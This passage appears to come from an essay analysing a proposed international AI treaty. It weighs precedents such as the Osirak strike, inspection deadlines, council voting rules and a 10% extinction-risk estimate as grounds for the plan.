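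Scher and colleagues compare their plan to past interventions against violations of arms control agreements, but the record gives little support for the legality of force. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, fearing that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. Governments said much less when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Their muted response is weak evidence that they thought the raid lawful, since some may just have been relieved.

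The draft tries to prevent hasty attacks by setting deadlines of hours and days, so that members can wait for a ruling before they act. A state can also complain to the council if another misuses protective actions. The commentary concedes that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction enough to justify the costs and intrusions of their plan. Someone who shares that estimate may accept a significant risk of conflict to avoid extinction, but someone who thinks the probability is far lower, or that nobody can estimate it, has good reason to fear the plan more than the danger it is meant to prevent.

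Neither proposal would do much about the hypothetical developer, which is not seeking world dominance and whose system could be small enough to fall below both training limits. The affected state might still want to adapt the draft's inspection procedure, with a reply in days and access within 24 hours, for safety tests. But it would need to change the voting rule. An inspection requires consensus in the executive council, so the United States or China could block one at home, just as either can veto a Security Council resolution.
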